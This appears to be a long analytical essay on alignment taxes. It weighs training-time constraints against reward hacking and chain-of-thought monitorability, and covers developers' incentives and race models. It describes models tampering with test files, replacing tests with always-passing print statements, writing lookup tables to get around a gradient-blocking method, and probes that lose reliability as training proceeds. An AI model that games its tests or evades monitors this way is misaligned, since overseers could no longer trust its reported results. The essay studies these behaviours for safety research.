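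Recovering some of the lost monitorability may take fewer extra tokens than a simple trade-off would imply. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) started with models trained to shorten their reasoning, which had made them harder to monitor, and trained them further to make that reasoning more informative. Under a simple trade-off, a model that recovered 60% of the lost monitorability would keep only 40% of the reduction in tokens. Most of the retrained models did better than that on tests of science, general knowledge and mathematics. However, there were only two retraining runs per setting, and these models had learned to write less, which may be easier to correct than a model like Astra that has less need to write.

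## Testing the proposed predictors against the cases

A developer has to choose a constraint before training, when the only evidence is the task, the reward and some attempts by the untrained model. Six questions about a case help predict whether the constraint will raise or lower performance, and the developer can at least roughly answer all of them at that stage.

1. Where is the shortcut? It can be in the task input (a hint), the grader (an editable test), the process checker (a judge that prefers long solutions) or the final evaluation (a benchmark with leaked answers). To find it, the developer can ask a person or another model to earn a high reward without doing the task.
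2. Does the shortcut still work in the final evaluation? The developer can score attempts that use only the shortcut and compare them with honest ones.
3. Does the constraint add information or only remove options? A label on the first wrong step adds information, because the final reward doesn't show where a solution failed. A length limit only removes options.
4. How accurate is the checker, and how hard is it to exploit? On a labeled sample, the developer can measure the share c of violations that it catches and the share f of honest attempts that it wrongly flags.
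5. Do the constraint and the task compete? They do if one text has to both solve the problem and satisfy the checker, or if the combined reward lets a wrong attempt tie with or beat a right one.
6. How often does the model succeed honestly? The developer can close the shortcut and measure the success rate, s.

If the constraint regularly lets wrong attempts tie with or beat right ones, performance should fall. Otherwise, the prediction depends on whether there is a shortcut that earns reward in training. Blocking one should raise performance if honest work does better in the final evaluation, and lower it if the shortcut does better there too. Either effect requires the block to work, which, for a penalty as large as the reward for success, means c − f must exceed 1 − s. If there is no shortcut, a constraint that adds information should help, and one that only removes options should make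 little difference or hurt slightly.

### Answers that are easy to get wrong

A prediction has to specify exactly where the shortcut is. Khalifa and colleagues found that two models hacked the same puzzles in different ways. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had seen o4-mini's hacks, tampered with the test file in practically every hack. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone, changed the target number in the puzzle file. A monitor that checked only the test file for changes would have caught nearly all of the first model's hacks and none of the second's.

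A checker's resistance to exploitation is the hardest to measure in advance. Wong and colleagues trained a probe on examples of test tampering from three earlier training runs. When they repeated those runs with the probe as a monitor, the models did not hack and the probe stayed reliable. In seven runs with new seeds, which mainly changed the order of the training data, the probe still suppressed hacking, but the models' internal activity changed so much that the probe's score for the same text fell by an average of 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. A pilot run can therefore make a checker look more robust than it is.

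Several checkers can be better than one. When Sivakumaran and colleagues replaced REMUL's three listeners with one chosen at random, the gain in accuracy disappeared on both tests they tried.

The evidence that honest success matters is stronger, because one experiment varied it directly. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained two small models on programming problems and let them rewrite the tests. They capped how many of the 256 attempts in each training step could count as correct solutions. Lowering the cap from 50 to 10 made both models start hacking sooner. Because the problems stayed the same, this result separates the effect of scarce honest reward from other effects of difficulty.

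Their runs also show how a short pilot can mislead. On harder problems, both models often tried to rewrite the tests in the first 10 steps, but their own solutions failed the new tests. From about step 10 to step 25, they mostly tried to solve the problems. Then they began replacing the tests with print statements that always passed, and hacking became the dominant behavior. A developer who stopped at step 20 might have concluded that the problem had gone away.

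### Thirteen cases

The table applies the six questions to experiments from the earlier sections. A plus sign means performance rises, a minus sign means it falls, and a dash means there is no comparable figure or nothing to assess. For constraints that don't use a penalty, the prediction assumes that each constraint stops the shortcut it targets.

| Case | Shortcut, and whether it works in the evaluation | Adds information? | Checker | Can a wrong attempt tie with or beat a right one? | Honest success | Predicted | Observed | Measure |
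|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, step scores used to choose solutions | None found | Yes | Trained on human labels, not used as a reward | – | 69.6% with voting | + | +5.8 points | Final answers, MATH |
| Palandye and colleagues, step reward only | None found | Yes | Match with reference steps | Yes | – | − | +9.9 points | Final answers, GSM8K |
| Tan and colleagues, reasoning grades only | Process checker; no | Yes | Exploitable judge | Yes | – | − | Falls to 2.4% | Final answers, OlympiadBench |
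| Tan and colleagues, PAPO | Process checker; no | Yes | Same judge, compares right answers only | No | – | + | +5.0 points | Final answers, OlympiadBench |
| Kirchner and colleagues, prover-verifier game | Process checker; no | No | Small verifier, retrained each round | Yes | – | − | −20 points | Final answers |
| Kim and Lee, separate translator | Process checker; no | No | Small verifier, retrained each round | No | 57.0% | 0 | −0.1 points | Final answers |
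| Sivakumaran and colleagues, joint reward | Process checker; no | No | Three listeners | Yes | 51.3% | − | −4.2 points against answers only | Final answers, Qwen3 |
| Jia, Benton and Easley, CoT Gradient | Hint or visible tests; no | No | None | No | – | + for both | + for hints, 0 for code | Problems with wrong hints; hidden tests |
| Zhao and colleagues, consistency reward | Task input; only when the added text is true | No | Agreement between reasoning and answer | Yes, a tie | – | − | − | Resistance to misleading text |
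| Khalifa and colleagues, penalty | Grader; no | Yes | Exact | No | – | + | + | True reward |
| Khalifa and colleagues, strict prohibition | Grader; no | No | None | No | – | + | From below 0.04 to 0 | True reward |
| Wong and colleagues, biographies with improved judge | Grader; yes for total score, no for confirmed facts | Yes | Capable judge | No | – | − and + | −0.21 and +0.21 | Total score; share of confirmed facts |
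| DeepSeek, language reward for R1 | None found | No | Share of words in the target language | Only in extreme cases | – | 0 or − | Slight − | Benchmark performance |

Ten of the thirteen rows match the predictions, but this doesn't estimate how often the predictions would be right for a new study, because the six questions come from the same experiments that the table uses to test them. Someone making such a table can also adjust the wording of the questions and the choice of rows until most rows fit. Some rows come from the same study, and almost all the models are small.

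The table may also overrepresent constraints that raised performance, because researchers are more likely to publish a method that works. The failures aren't a fair sample either, because the reasoning-only reward and the joint reward appear in papers that propose something better, and researchers have less reason to tune a baseline.

### The same penalty with and without a loophole

Wu and Tang's main experiment is a cleaner test because they applied the same constraints with the loophole open and closed. They wrote pairs of sentences about situations outside programming, with one sentence describing a shortcut and the other describing the job done properly. They averaged the difference in a model's internal activity between the two to get a "shortcut direction". During training, they reduced the reward for attempts whose activity pointed further in that direction than the group's average.

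If the predictors are right, the penalty should help when there is a loophole to exploit and do little otherwise. The table shows the share of LeetCode test problems that each model solved when it could not change the tests.

| Model | Loophole during training | No penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | Open | 1.2% | 12.0% |
| Phi-4-mini | Closed | 15.2% | 15.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Open | 1.9% | 5.1% |
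| Llama 3.2 3B | Closed | 6.8% | 6.8% |

A penalty based on verdicts from the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the same pattern. It raised Phi-4-mini's score from 1.2% to 8.1% with the loophole open and barely changed it (15.2% to 15.0%) with the loophole closed. A cruder shortcut penalty, which subtracted an amount that did not depend on the size of the reward, lowered the score to 12.7% with the loophole closed. Wu and Tang attribute differences of this size to the limited number of test problems, but the predictors also suggest a small loss when there is nothing to fix. In both models, closing the loophole worked better than penalizing its use.

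According to the paper, the penalty uses the model's activity at the last token of the prompt. That activity would be the same for every attempt at a problem, so the penalty would have no effect. The researchers presumably measured something else.

Two other studies test rewards for faithfulness. *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) labels a reasoning step as faithful if the documents supplied with the question support it, whether or not the step reflects what produced the answer. Among the human-labeled solutions that contained an unsupported step, 49.5% still reached the right answer, so a reward for answers alone would miss many of these errors. Because step labels add information here, the predictors suggest a gain. Adding the labels to reinforcement learning did improve both accuracy and the reliability of the reasoning.

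The gain may depend on the choice of questions. From two sets of exam questions, Pham and colleagues removed those that could not be answered from the passage alone, which were 65% of one set and 52% of the other. Many of the removed questions were about hypothetical facts not in the passage. A model that had to support every step from the passage would probably do worse on them.

*Why2Speak* (2026) reports a less successful attempt, which rewarded a model when changes to its reasoning affected its behavior, as they should if the model relies on that reasoning. But the model could earn this reward by depending on whether any reasoning text was present, whatever it said. The predictors suggest that such an exploitable checker would hurt performance, but neither performance nor faithfulness changed measurably. Results varied more among three runs with the same accuracy-only reward than between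 different rewards. Similar variation could affect several single-run comparisons in the larger table.

### Where the predictions fail

The predictors fail most clearly on the strict prohibition in Countdown-Code. The shortcut was worthless under the true reward and the prohibition stopped most of the hacking, so performance should have risen, but the model solved nothing. The model did much better under the lenient prohibition, and none of the six questions would have distinguished the two wordings.

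The predictors describe which behavior earns the most reward, but not whether training will produce it. A developer could partly correct for this by measuring, before training, how often the model succeeds honestly with the prohibition in the prompt. If the prohibition lowers that rate, the wording is a problem. This check would miss a collapse that begins only during training.

A related gap is that a model may never find an available shortcut, so a penalty has little to prevent. Most of the Countdown-Code models did not find the shortcut before they imitated hacked examples. In another experiment, Khalifa and colleagues gave small models 2,000 examples to imitate and varied the share that contained hacks. When 5% contained hacks, Qwen2.5-3B later hacked about 19% of the time, and at 10% or 20% it hacked roughly half the time. Llama 3.2 3B ended up hacking close to 80% of the time at all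 three shares, but it got there sooner when the share was higher. A seventh question is therefore whether a model trained without the constraint is likely to find the shortcut.

The predictors fail in a different way on the step reward in Palandye and colleagues' experiment. The reward could favor a wrong solution with mostly correct steps over a right solution that took another route, yet accuracy rose, probably because rewarding partial progress made up for poor search. In the harmful cases, a wrong attempt is favored for something other than progress, such as being persuasive, long or easy to agree with. Rewording the fifth question to include this distinction makes it fit this case, but if we revise the list after each failure, it will always fit the cases we already know.

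Joint rewards can also hurt both aims, whereas competition alone would suggest that one improves at the other's expense. REMUL's joint reward slightly lowered both Qwen3's accuracy and its disclosure of hints. Under that reward, a right answer that three continuations reproduced earned as much as a wrong answer that six reproduced. GRPO would treat these attempts as equally good, although each reward alone would favor a different one. This can explain why learning stalled. The small declines below the starting point might be chance.

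In Wong and colleagues' medical task, using easier training examples and excluding flagged answers each made the probe more effective against flattery, but in biography writing both changes slightly weakened its effect on invented facts. There, the probe caught 68% of the relevant examples in its own training data but only about 30% of the inventions that emerged during reinforcement learning. Excluding flagged answers does little if the probe misses most of the bad ones. Easier examples may also matter less when a model can always earn more reward by inventing another fact, however many true ones it knows.

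CoT Gradient had similarly mixed results, helping with wrong hints but not with code repair. It blocks only the direct path from the prompt to the answer, so a model can get around it by writing out a lookup table in its reasoning before it answers. To predict such cases, a developer has to know how the shortcut works as well as where it is.

### Evidence from people

Researchers who study human judgment have long compared process accountability, where people have to justify how they reached a decision, with outcome accountability, where only the result counts. These experiments offer independent evidence on the fourth predictor, the accuracy of the checker. Judging the procedure is an accurate way to judge the work if people can put a good procedure into words and it reliably produces good results. It should help less or do harm if success depends on something hard to explain.

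de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, ran three studies in which people estimated a quantity from several cues. In what psychologists call an elemental task, each cue adds a fixed amount. The price of a house might be so much per room plus so much for a garden. In a configural task, the effect of one cue depends on another, as when a garden adds value only to a large house.

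Process accountability consistently improved judgments in elemental tasks compared with outcome accountability, but had no such advantage in configural tasks. De Langhe and colleagues argue that process accountability encourages people to work out how much each cue matters, which helps only when the cues' effects add up. In two of the studies, the size of the effect also depended on people's analytical intelligence and thinking style.

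Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) studied a much harder task over a longer period in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*. For ten months, 1,850 people forecast political events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. All received the same training. The researchers then randomly assigned them to be judged on accuracy, on process, or on both equally.

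Half of the process score came from behavior, such as how often people updated their forecasts and how many links they included in their explanations. The researchers chose these measures because the measures had predicted accuracy in the three previous years. The other half came from trained forecasters' ratings of the explanations. The Brier score in the table measures forecasting error, from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for complete certainty in the wrong outcome. Answering 50% to every yes-or-no question would give a score of 0.5.

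| Judged on | Brier score of the group's average forecast | Share of readings after which the reader changed a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Process | 0.330 | 10.6% |
| Process and accuracy | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Accuracy | 0.277 | 8.2% |

People judged on their process wrote more persuasive explanations but made less accurate forecasts, which resembles the legibility tax. Their explanations weren't misleading, though. When readers changed their forecasts, they improved them 85% of the time, and the average improvement did not depend on which group had written the explanation.

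The gap in accuracy grew over the ten months. Chang and colleagues suggest that standard practices help at first but later discourage people from trying other strategies. People who reported following the recommended practices were still more accurate in every group, so the practices were still of some use, but rewarding people for following them was less effective than rewarding accuracy. For individual forecasters, the overall difference was small and disappeared under another measure of error.

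Other experiments give the predictors less support. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017), in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, expected that having to justify judgments would help in an elemental task and hurt in a configural one. Participants used features such as leg length to estimate how poisonous imaginary bugs were. In 20 of 250 practice trials, some participants had to explain their judgment so that another person could reproduce it.

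In the configural task, the average error on a scale from 0 to 50 was 6.2 for people who gave justifications and 5.5 for those who did not. In the elemental task, the errors were 6.2 and 5.8. The statistical analysis favored no effect in the configural task by more than five to one, and the researchers found no effect in the elemental task either. Everyone in Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments earned money for accuracy, so the experiments tested whether justification helps in addition to outcome incentives. De Langhe and colleagues tested whether it works better than outcome accountability, so the result does not directly contradict the 2011 studies.

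*The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (2022), a meta-analysis of nine experiments, found no significant overall difference between process and outcome accountability. Process accountability did better in simple tasks, by 0.96 standard deviations, and outcome accountability did better in complex ones, by 0.48, but results still varied greatly within each group. One weakness of the analysis is that it gives a task about predicting the popularity of phones the same complexity score as the ten-month forecasting tournament. Another is that it lists one experiment with exactly the same sample sizes as that tournament, which looks like a copying error.

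The dissertation *The Accountable Animal* reports that process accountability discourages people from relying on feelings and sudden insight, which lowers their performance on some tasks. Another dissertation, *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), found that accountability generally did not improve judgments about highly random or politically charged matters, and sometimes made them worse.

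The benefit of process accountability seems to depend on the task's structure, mostly as the predictor suggests, but the failed attempt to reproduce the pattern leaves real doubt. The comparison with language models also has limits. People may perform worse because they feel watched, and an explanation doesn't change them the way a training update changes a model's weights.

### A forecast that could fail

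A variation on Jia, Benton and Easley's code-repair task can serve as a new case. In the original training, a small model learned to pass the visible tests with lookup tables. Suppose a developer repeats that training but adds a judge that flags such tables. A program earns 1 point for passing the visible tests and loses 1 point if the judge flags it. The developer wants to know whether the penalty will help the model pass more hidden tests.

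The shortcut is in the grader, because the visible tests determine the reward and a lookup table can pass them while being nearly useless on hidden tests. Unconstrained training is likely to find this shortcut, since every method in the original experiment did. The judge adds information by distinguishing real repairs from fake ones. A correct program that the judge wrongly flags earns the same reward as an ordinary failure, but this should be rare if the judge is accurate.

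The remaining answers require measurements, so the following figures are assumptions. On a labeled sample, the judge catches 85% of lookup tables and wrongly flags 5% of honest programs. With the visible tests removed from the prompt, the untrained model repairs 30% of the programs. The expected rewards are then

lookup table: 1 − 0.85 = 0.15

honest repair: 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25.

Honest repair earns more, so the predicted effect on the hidden tests is positive. The margin is narrow. If training reduced the judge's catch rate below 75%, lookup tables would earn more. They would also earn more on harder programs if the model could repair only 15% of them, because honest repair would then earn 0.10.

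Averaged over ten seeds, the model trained with the penalty should therefore score at least 3 points higher on the hidden tests than the model trained without it. On the harder set, the difference should be less than 3 points. Reasonable probabilities might be 65% for the first forecast and 60% for the second. They are not higher because the model might use lookup tables only for programs it could not repair anyway, in which case blocking the tables would gain little.

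The developer should also have people label a sample of programs at the end of training. If the judge still catches more than 75% of lookup tables, false alarms are still rare, and the hidden-test score has not improved, the rule for combining the predictors has failed. If the catch rate has fallen sharply, the rule may be sound, but the measurement before training was a poor guide to how the judge would perform. A similar gain on both sets would count against the honest success rate as a predictor.

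## What the sign of the effect means for adoption

A developer might correctly predict that a penalty will make its model better at repairing programs and still decide not to use it, because customers may judge the model by a different score. Whether developers adopt a constraint depends on how buyers measure performance and who pays for the constraint.

### The argument of 2023 and what followed

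The idea that safety methods have drawbacks that discourage their use predates reasoning models. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, credit the alignment researcher Paul Christiano with the term "safety tax", another name for the alignment tax. In its 2023 post on process supervision, OpenAI argued that any such tax may hinder the adoption of safer methods because developers are under pressure to deploy the most capable model. Its process-supervised reward model selected correct answers more often than its outcome-supervised one, so OpenAI concluded that the tax was negative "at least in the math domain" and that this could lead more developers to use process supervision. OpenAI welcomed wider use because process supervision directly rewards a chain of thought that people endorse.

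OpenAI acknowledged that nobody knew how far the result would generalize beyond mathematics. The result also came from ranking finished solutions, not from training on step rewards.

Developers publish too little about their training to show how widely process supervision spread, but several public decisions went against it. DeepSeek trained R1 without process reward models, although the company later used a learned verifier for proofs. OpenAI adopted a policy of not grading the chain of thought during reinforcement learning. The Frontier Model Forum's *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), a brief from an industry body of leading AI developers, notes that process supervision may require training the chain of thought, which could make the chain of thought less useful to a monitor. OpenAI had counted direct pressure on the reasoning as a safety benefit in 2023, but by 2026 the industry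 was treating it as a possible safety risk. The brief leaves open that process supervision may still be the right approach.

### A penalty that improves the model and lowers its score

A constraint with a real and general benefit may still look bad to customers. Suppose a coding model solves 50 of 100 tasks but passes 80 on a public benchmark with exploitable tests. A penalty for exploiting tests raises the number solved to 60 but lowers the number passed to 65. If every real solution also passes the benchmark, the number of tasks passed without a real solution falls from 30 to 5.

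| Per 100 tasks (invented figures) | No penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Passes on the benchmark | 80 | 65 |
| Tasks really solved | 50 | 60 |
| Passes that do not solve the task | 30 | 5 |
| Visible failures | 20 | 35 |

The developer's choice depends on its customers. Let λ be the share of its revenue that comes from customers who follow the public benchmark, while the rest comes from customers who measure true performance. If a point on either measure moves the same proportion of the corresponding revenue, the penalty changes revenue in proportion to

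10(1 − λ) − 15λ = 10 − 25λ.

Accepting the penalty is worthwhile only if fewer than 40% of sales depend on the benchmark. If the monitor's computing costs equal another 2 points, the limit drops to 32%. The limit could be even lower if customers look only at the top of the ranking, because falling from first place to fifth might then cost far more than 15 points' worth of sales.

A buyer with good private tests would prefer the penalized model, but the tests need to be fairly large. If a buyer tries both models on 30 tasks, and their results are independent, the worse model will match or beat the better one about a quarter of the time. With 300 tasks, this happens less than 1% of the time. A large bank can probably afford to write and lock 300 realistic tests, while a small firm is more likely to rely on the public ranking.

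Trying the models in ordinary work might not correct the mistake quickly. If a firm's own tests are exploitable and it accepts any program that passes them, it would see 35 failures from the penalized model and only 20 from the other. It would discover the 30 false successes later, when the programs broke, and might not trace them to the model.

A regulator would also care about people who are neither buyers nor sellers, such as patients whose records a faulty program exposes. For them, the drop from 30 false successes to 5 could matter more than the 10 additional real solutions. The regulator could make the penalty compulsory, but it would first have to make sure the penalty was well designed, which a ban on any contact with the test file is not.

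A law could instead require developers to report results on locked tests. The visible scores would then be 50 without the penalty and 60 with it, so the developer would have a reason to adopt the penalty or find a better one. A benchmark's maintainers could achieve much the same without a law. *BAITBENCH* showed that a held-out test can expose gains that come from shortcuts, although somebody has to keep building such tests as models find new shortcuts.

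Rules can also backfire when several companies shape a product. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a regulator, a company that builds a general-purpose system and specialists who adapt it. Each company cares about both safety and performance but weighs them differently. In this model, weak safety regulation can make the final products less safe. In an example with three specialists, regulating both the general-purpose developer and the specialists avoided the problem.

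### Who pays for a constraint

A single figure for the alignment tax hides the fact that different people pay different parts of it.

| Cost | Who bears it | When it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Extra training compute | The developer | Once per training run |
| Extra inference compute | The developer under a flat subscription, the customer when paying per token | With every use |
| Lost benchmark rank | The developer | Until rivals adopt the constraint or the benchmark changes |
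| Harm from leaving the constraint out | Customers and outsiders | During use, often after a delay |

Training costs are easier to absorb when a model is widely used. If a monitor adds $2 million to a training run and the model later performs a billion tasks, the cost is 0.2 cents per task. A requirement for longer reasoning that adds 1 cent per task would cost $10 million over those billion tasks, and the total would keep growing with use. OpenAI's monitorability tax is mostly a per-task cost, so it may meet more resistance than a penalty that applies only during training.

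A developer that falls in the ranking is worse off, but its rivals move up, so the loss is mostly a transfer between companies. If every developer adopted the penalty in the example and lost 15 points, the ranking would stay the same and customers would get better models. An agreement among developers could therefore prevent this loss, though they would still have to pay for the computation.

A developer can lose money by adopting a constraint that benefits society if most of the harm it prevents would fall on other people. Suppose a constraint costs $1 million and prevents $5 million of expected harm, of which the developer would bear only $500,000 through lawsuits and lost customers. Adopting it would produce a net benefit of $4 million for society but a net loss of $500,000 for the developer. Better benchmarks would not change this, because the developer would lose money even if it measured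 everything correctly. Greater liability could change it by making the developer pay for more of the harm.

### What models of a race predict

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition affects safety in a simple race between n teams. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so more safety always slows a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins and succeeds. The enmity e ranges from 0, where teams don't care which of them succeeds, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

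In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. They all choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team then lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/μ. It also adds a risk of ε in the 1/n of cases that it would have won anyway, which costs ε/n. No team wants to change its choice when the two are equal, which gives

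s = μ/(en),

or full safety if this exceeds 1. With μ and e both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, so the probability of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. Halving the enmity among the five teams reduces it to 60%.

The model can't represent a constraint that improves performance, but a small extension can, and it puts OpenAI's 2023 argument in mathematical form. Let κ be the amount of score a team loses per unit of safety, so that the team with the highest c − κs wins. When κ is positive, the same reasoning gives s = μ/(κen), so halving κ doubles the level of safety, up to the maximum. When κ is zero or negative, a team gains nothing by reducing safety, so every team chooses full safety however many rivals it has.

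But κ depends on what decides the winner of the race. For the invented penalty, κ is negative if the most capable model wins and positive if customers choose the winner by its score on the exploitable benchmark. Competition would encourage developers to adopt the penalty in the first case and drop it in the second.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that one team takes the whole prize, that only the winner can cause a disaster, and that all teams are equally hostile to each other and judge the risks correctly. Companies that release rival products every few months only partly fit these assumptions. The model is useful for predicting the direction of effects, but its probabilities are not forecasts.

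Less intuitively, giving teams more information can increase the risk of disaster. For two teams with e = 1 and μ = 2, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give no risk if the teams know nothing about capabilities, 33% if each knows only its own, and about 42% if all capabilities are public. A team that learns it is weak has reason to take risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has to cut its safety to stay ahead.

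Openness helps in other models. Jensen and colleagues describe work by Emery-Xu and others in which revealing capabilities reduces risk unless rivalry is intense and cutting corners almost guarantees a win. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms choosing how fast to advance, in which hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. The theory therefore doesn't establish a general rule on whether companies should tell each other how capable their models are.

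Robert Trager and four co-authors developed a model of what happens when safety becomes easier to achieve. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* introduces an interactive version, in which companies choose from a curve showing the best performance available at each level of safety. Suppose a company can build a system with a performance of 60 at a 10% risk of disaster, and a discovery cuts the risk at that performance to 5%. The company could keep the safer system, or use the discovery to reach a performance of 70 and accept a 10% risk again. Economists call the second response risk compensation. People do this with seatbelts too, but competition makes the effect stronger and can erase the discovery's whole safety benefit.

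But if companies are already near the highest performance they can practically reach, they have little use for extra risk, so cheaper safety reduces the danger. Since careless companies are more likely to be in this position, the model oddly implies that safety discoveries may help most where companies care least about safety. It can even produce cases where a discovery increases total risk, but Modeling Cooperation considers these highly unlikely in practice because they require restrictive assumptions.

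The model leaves out discoveries that push the limit of performance outward, as a constraint with a negative tax might. Modeling Cooperation expects some risk compensation here too, though probably less than when companies are far from the limit. For instance, a developer that trains a more honest and more capable coding model might let it work with less supervision. The constraint would then reduce risk by less than its makers expected, even if it succeeded on every measure of the coding model.

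Jensen and colleagues built the size of the tax into a related model. A company divides its compute between performance, p, and safety, s, which here means the odds of avoiding a disaster. Safety follows

s = A · X_s^α · p^(−θ),

where X_s is the compute spent on safety, A and α describe how productive that spending is, and θ is the severity of the tax. A positive θ means that more capable systems are harder to make safe. It can be zero or negative when only safe systems perform well in the market, and their example is self-driving cars, which few people would buy if they were unsafe.

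If performance and safety each grow with the square root of the compute spent on them, a company that quadruples both budgets doubles its performance and multiplies its odds of avoiding disaster by 2^(1 − θ), where θ is the tax. Odds of 4 to 1 (80%) rise to 8 to 1 (89%) if θ is 0 and fall to 2 to 1 (67%) if θ is 2. Cheaper compute can therefore make an industry safer or more dangerous, depending on the tax.

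The tax also affects which company a government should subsidize. When the tax is small, rivals of similar ability can both maintain high safety, and helping the weaker one does little harm. When it is large, closing the gap between them encourages both to skimp on safety, so supporting the stronger company is usually safer. These results assume that buyers and companies can judge performance accurately. If companies win by scoring well on an exploitable benchmark, their incentives depend on the tax on the benchmark score, which can be large even when the tax on true performance is negative.

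### Whether to work on constraints that pay for themselves

People who want to make AI safer disagree about whether to spend their limited time on constraints that also improve performance. Supporters argue that even careless companies may adopt such constraints, because adoption requires no law, treaty or goodwill. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom* argues that financial incentives may lead reckless labs to reject even convincing safety research. Cautious labs face the same incentives, but their leaders' values offer some protection. These labs may turn down profitable contracts for safety reasons and lose revenue and investment. A costly constraint could add to that disadvantage without changing what the reckless labs do, whereas a profitable one would not add to it.

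However, safety researchers could make more difference by working on constraints that hurt performance, because companies might never adopt these without outside pressure. Companies already search hard for ways to improve performance. If they would have found a helpful constraint within a year anyway, a safety researcher who discovers it now has gained only one year of use. Constraints that improve performance also make models more capable, which may speed up the development of dangerous systems.

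Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* offers some support to both sides. Its author thinks it reasonably likely that a few people inside AI companies will reduce risk substantially by implementing techniques that require little sacrifice, and advises researchers to avoid extremely inconvenient proposals. But the author has become less attached to this approach and now puts relatively more weight on pushing companies to make bigger sacrifices. The post does not base these views on a claim that low-sacrifice techniques would spread by themselves.

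The claim that companies would adopt profitable constraints anyway is most convincing when the gain appears in a score they already track. Developers need little persuasion to try a method like PAPO, which raised accuracy on public mathematics benchmarks. The claim is much less convincing for the invented penalty, because a developer who follows the benchmark would see a 15-point loss and might abandon the penalty. Building a locked version of the benchmark could change that decision without a new safety method, and seems a better use of effort than searching for more ways to raise scores that companies already optimize.

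The concern about capabilities is harder to answer, because a penalty that replaces fake solutions with real ones does make a model more useful, including for AI research. Redwood Research points out that greater capability can also lead a well-meaning developer to spend more on safety, if the developer benefits less from each further increase in speed. That effect weakens when the advance spreads to rivals through new products, hiring or conversations. Whether the faster progress outweighs the better behavior probably depends on the constraint, and none of the training experiments measured this tradeoff.

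In some situations, the burden a constraint imposes is also a poor guide to whether developers will adopt it. Redwood Research distinguishes a developer that shares the safety advocate's concerns, or gives safety staff a fixed budget, from one that responds to regulators, the public or poorly informed employees. The first will tend to choose whatever reduces risk most for a given burden, while the second will choose whatever satisfies the people pressuring it. The second might readily forbid its models to edit tests, since anyone can understand the rule and an outsider can check it. A promise to avoid a certain kind of architecture could reduce risk more but attract less support, because few people would know whether the company had kept it.

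### Commitments and proposals on costly constraints

The Frontier Model Forum's brief asks developers to treat monitorability as a key safety feature and to publish evaluations of it. It also asks them to prefer architectures that need a written chain of thought for long reasoning, until other methods of understanding models provide similar insight. It suggests, for example, that a developer might give up a slight gain in capability if the change would make the reasoning much harder to read.

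That is a mild commitment, because the sacrifice is small and the benefit is large. The brief qualifies its advice on architecture with "all else equal" and says that other considerations may override several of its recommendations. All else will seldom be equal when an architecture makes models much more capable. If GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, as reported, it uses a kind of design that the brief advised developers to avoid when they could.

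The brief also advises against training reasoning to "look nice", so it does not recommend publishing internal chains of thought. If customers could read them, a company would have a commercial reason to tidy them up. Making them visible to the market could therefore reduce safety, whereas a locked benchmark increases it.

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) recommends that companies regularly report their models' opaque serial depth, to disclose how much monitorability they are giving up. Opaque serial depth is roughly the longest chain of computation a model can carry out without writing anything readable. The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including internal prototypes. Interviews with employees, combined with a way for employees to report false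 statements, might be enough for an outside evaluator to check the reports without seeing the designs.

Companies would also share evidence about monitorability, for example every six months. Outside experts would see the unredacted results and could run further tests. In one proposed test, researchers would train a model to pursue a hidden task and see whether a monitor reading its reasoning could catch the model doing so. Each company would publish a policy on how it trades performance against monitorability. Redwood Research wants prototypes included partly because abandoning a design is easier early in development, before a company has built its products around it.

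The proposal does not require a company to accept any loss of performance, but it would let outsiders notice when a company had chosen performance over monitorability, which customers cannot currently see from a benchmark. The company would have to reveal some intellectual property. The concern about public information from the race models applies only partly, since a report on serial depth reveals less about who is ahead than a capability score would, though it could still help rivals identify a successful design.

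Microsoft's draft code of conduct, published on September 14, 2026, comes closest to explicitly accepting a lower score. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the company's models must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Reuters' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) reports that a model would have to treat any violation of the code as a failure and never resist correction or shutdown.

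How much such a rule lowers a model's score depends on how testers count violations. If a model can complete 70 of 100 tasks within the rules and another 15 only by breaking them, obeying the code lowers its score from 85 to 70 on a benchmark that checks only completion. If the testers count violations as failures, as METR normally does, the model scores 70 whether or not it obeys. Microsoft would therefore benefit if other testers adopted its code's definition of failure.

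*Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the draft also requires models to keep their reasoning visible and stay within the bounds their operators set. Depending on how Microsoft trains for it, the visibility requirement could conflict with the Frontier Model Forum's advice against training reasoning to look nice.

The code applies to Microsoft's in-house models, and the company had not yet used it in training when it published the draft. *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the company planned to revise the text after a six-week consultation and use it to guide development from 2027. The code's first real test will come when a Microsoft model scores lower on a benchmark than a rival that did not follow the code's rules.
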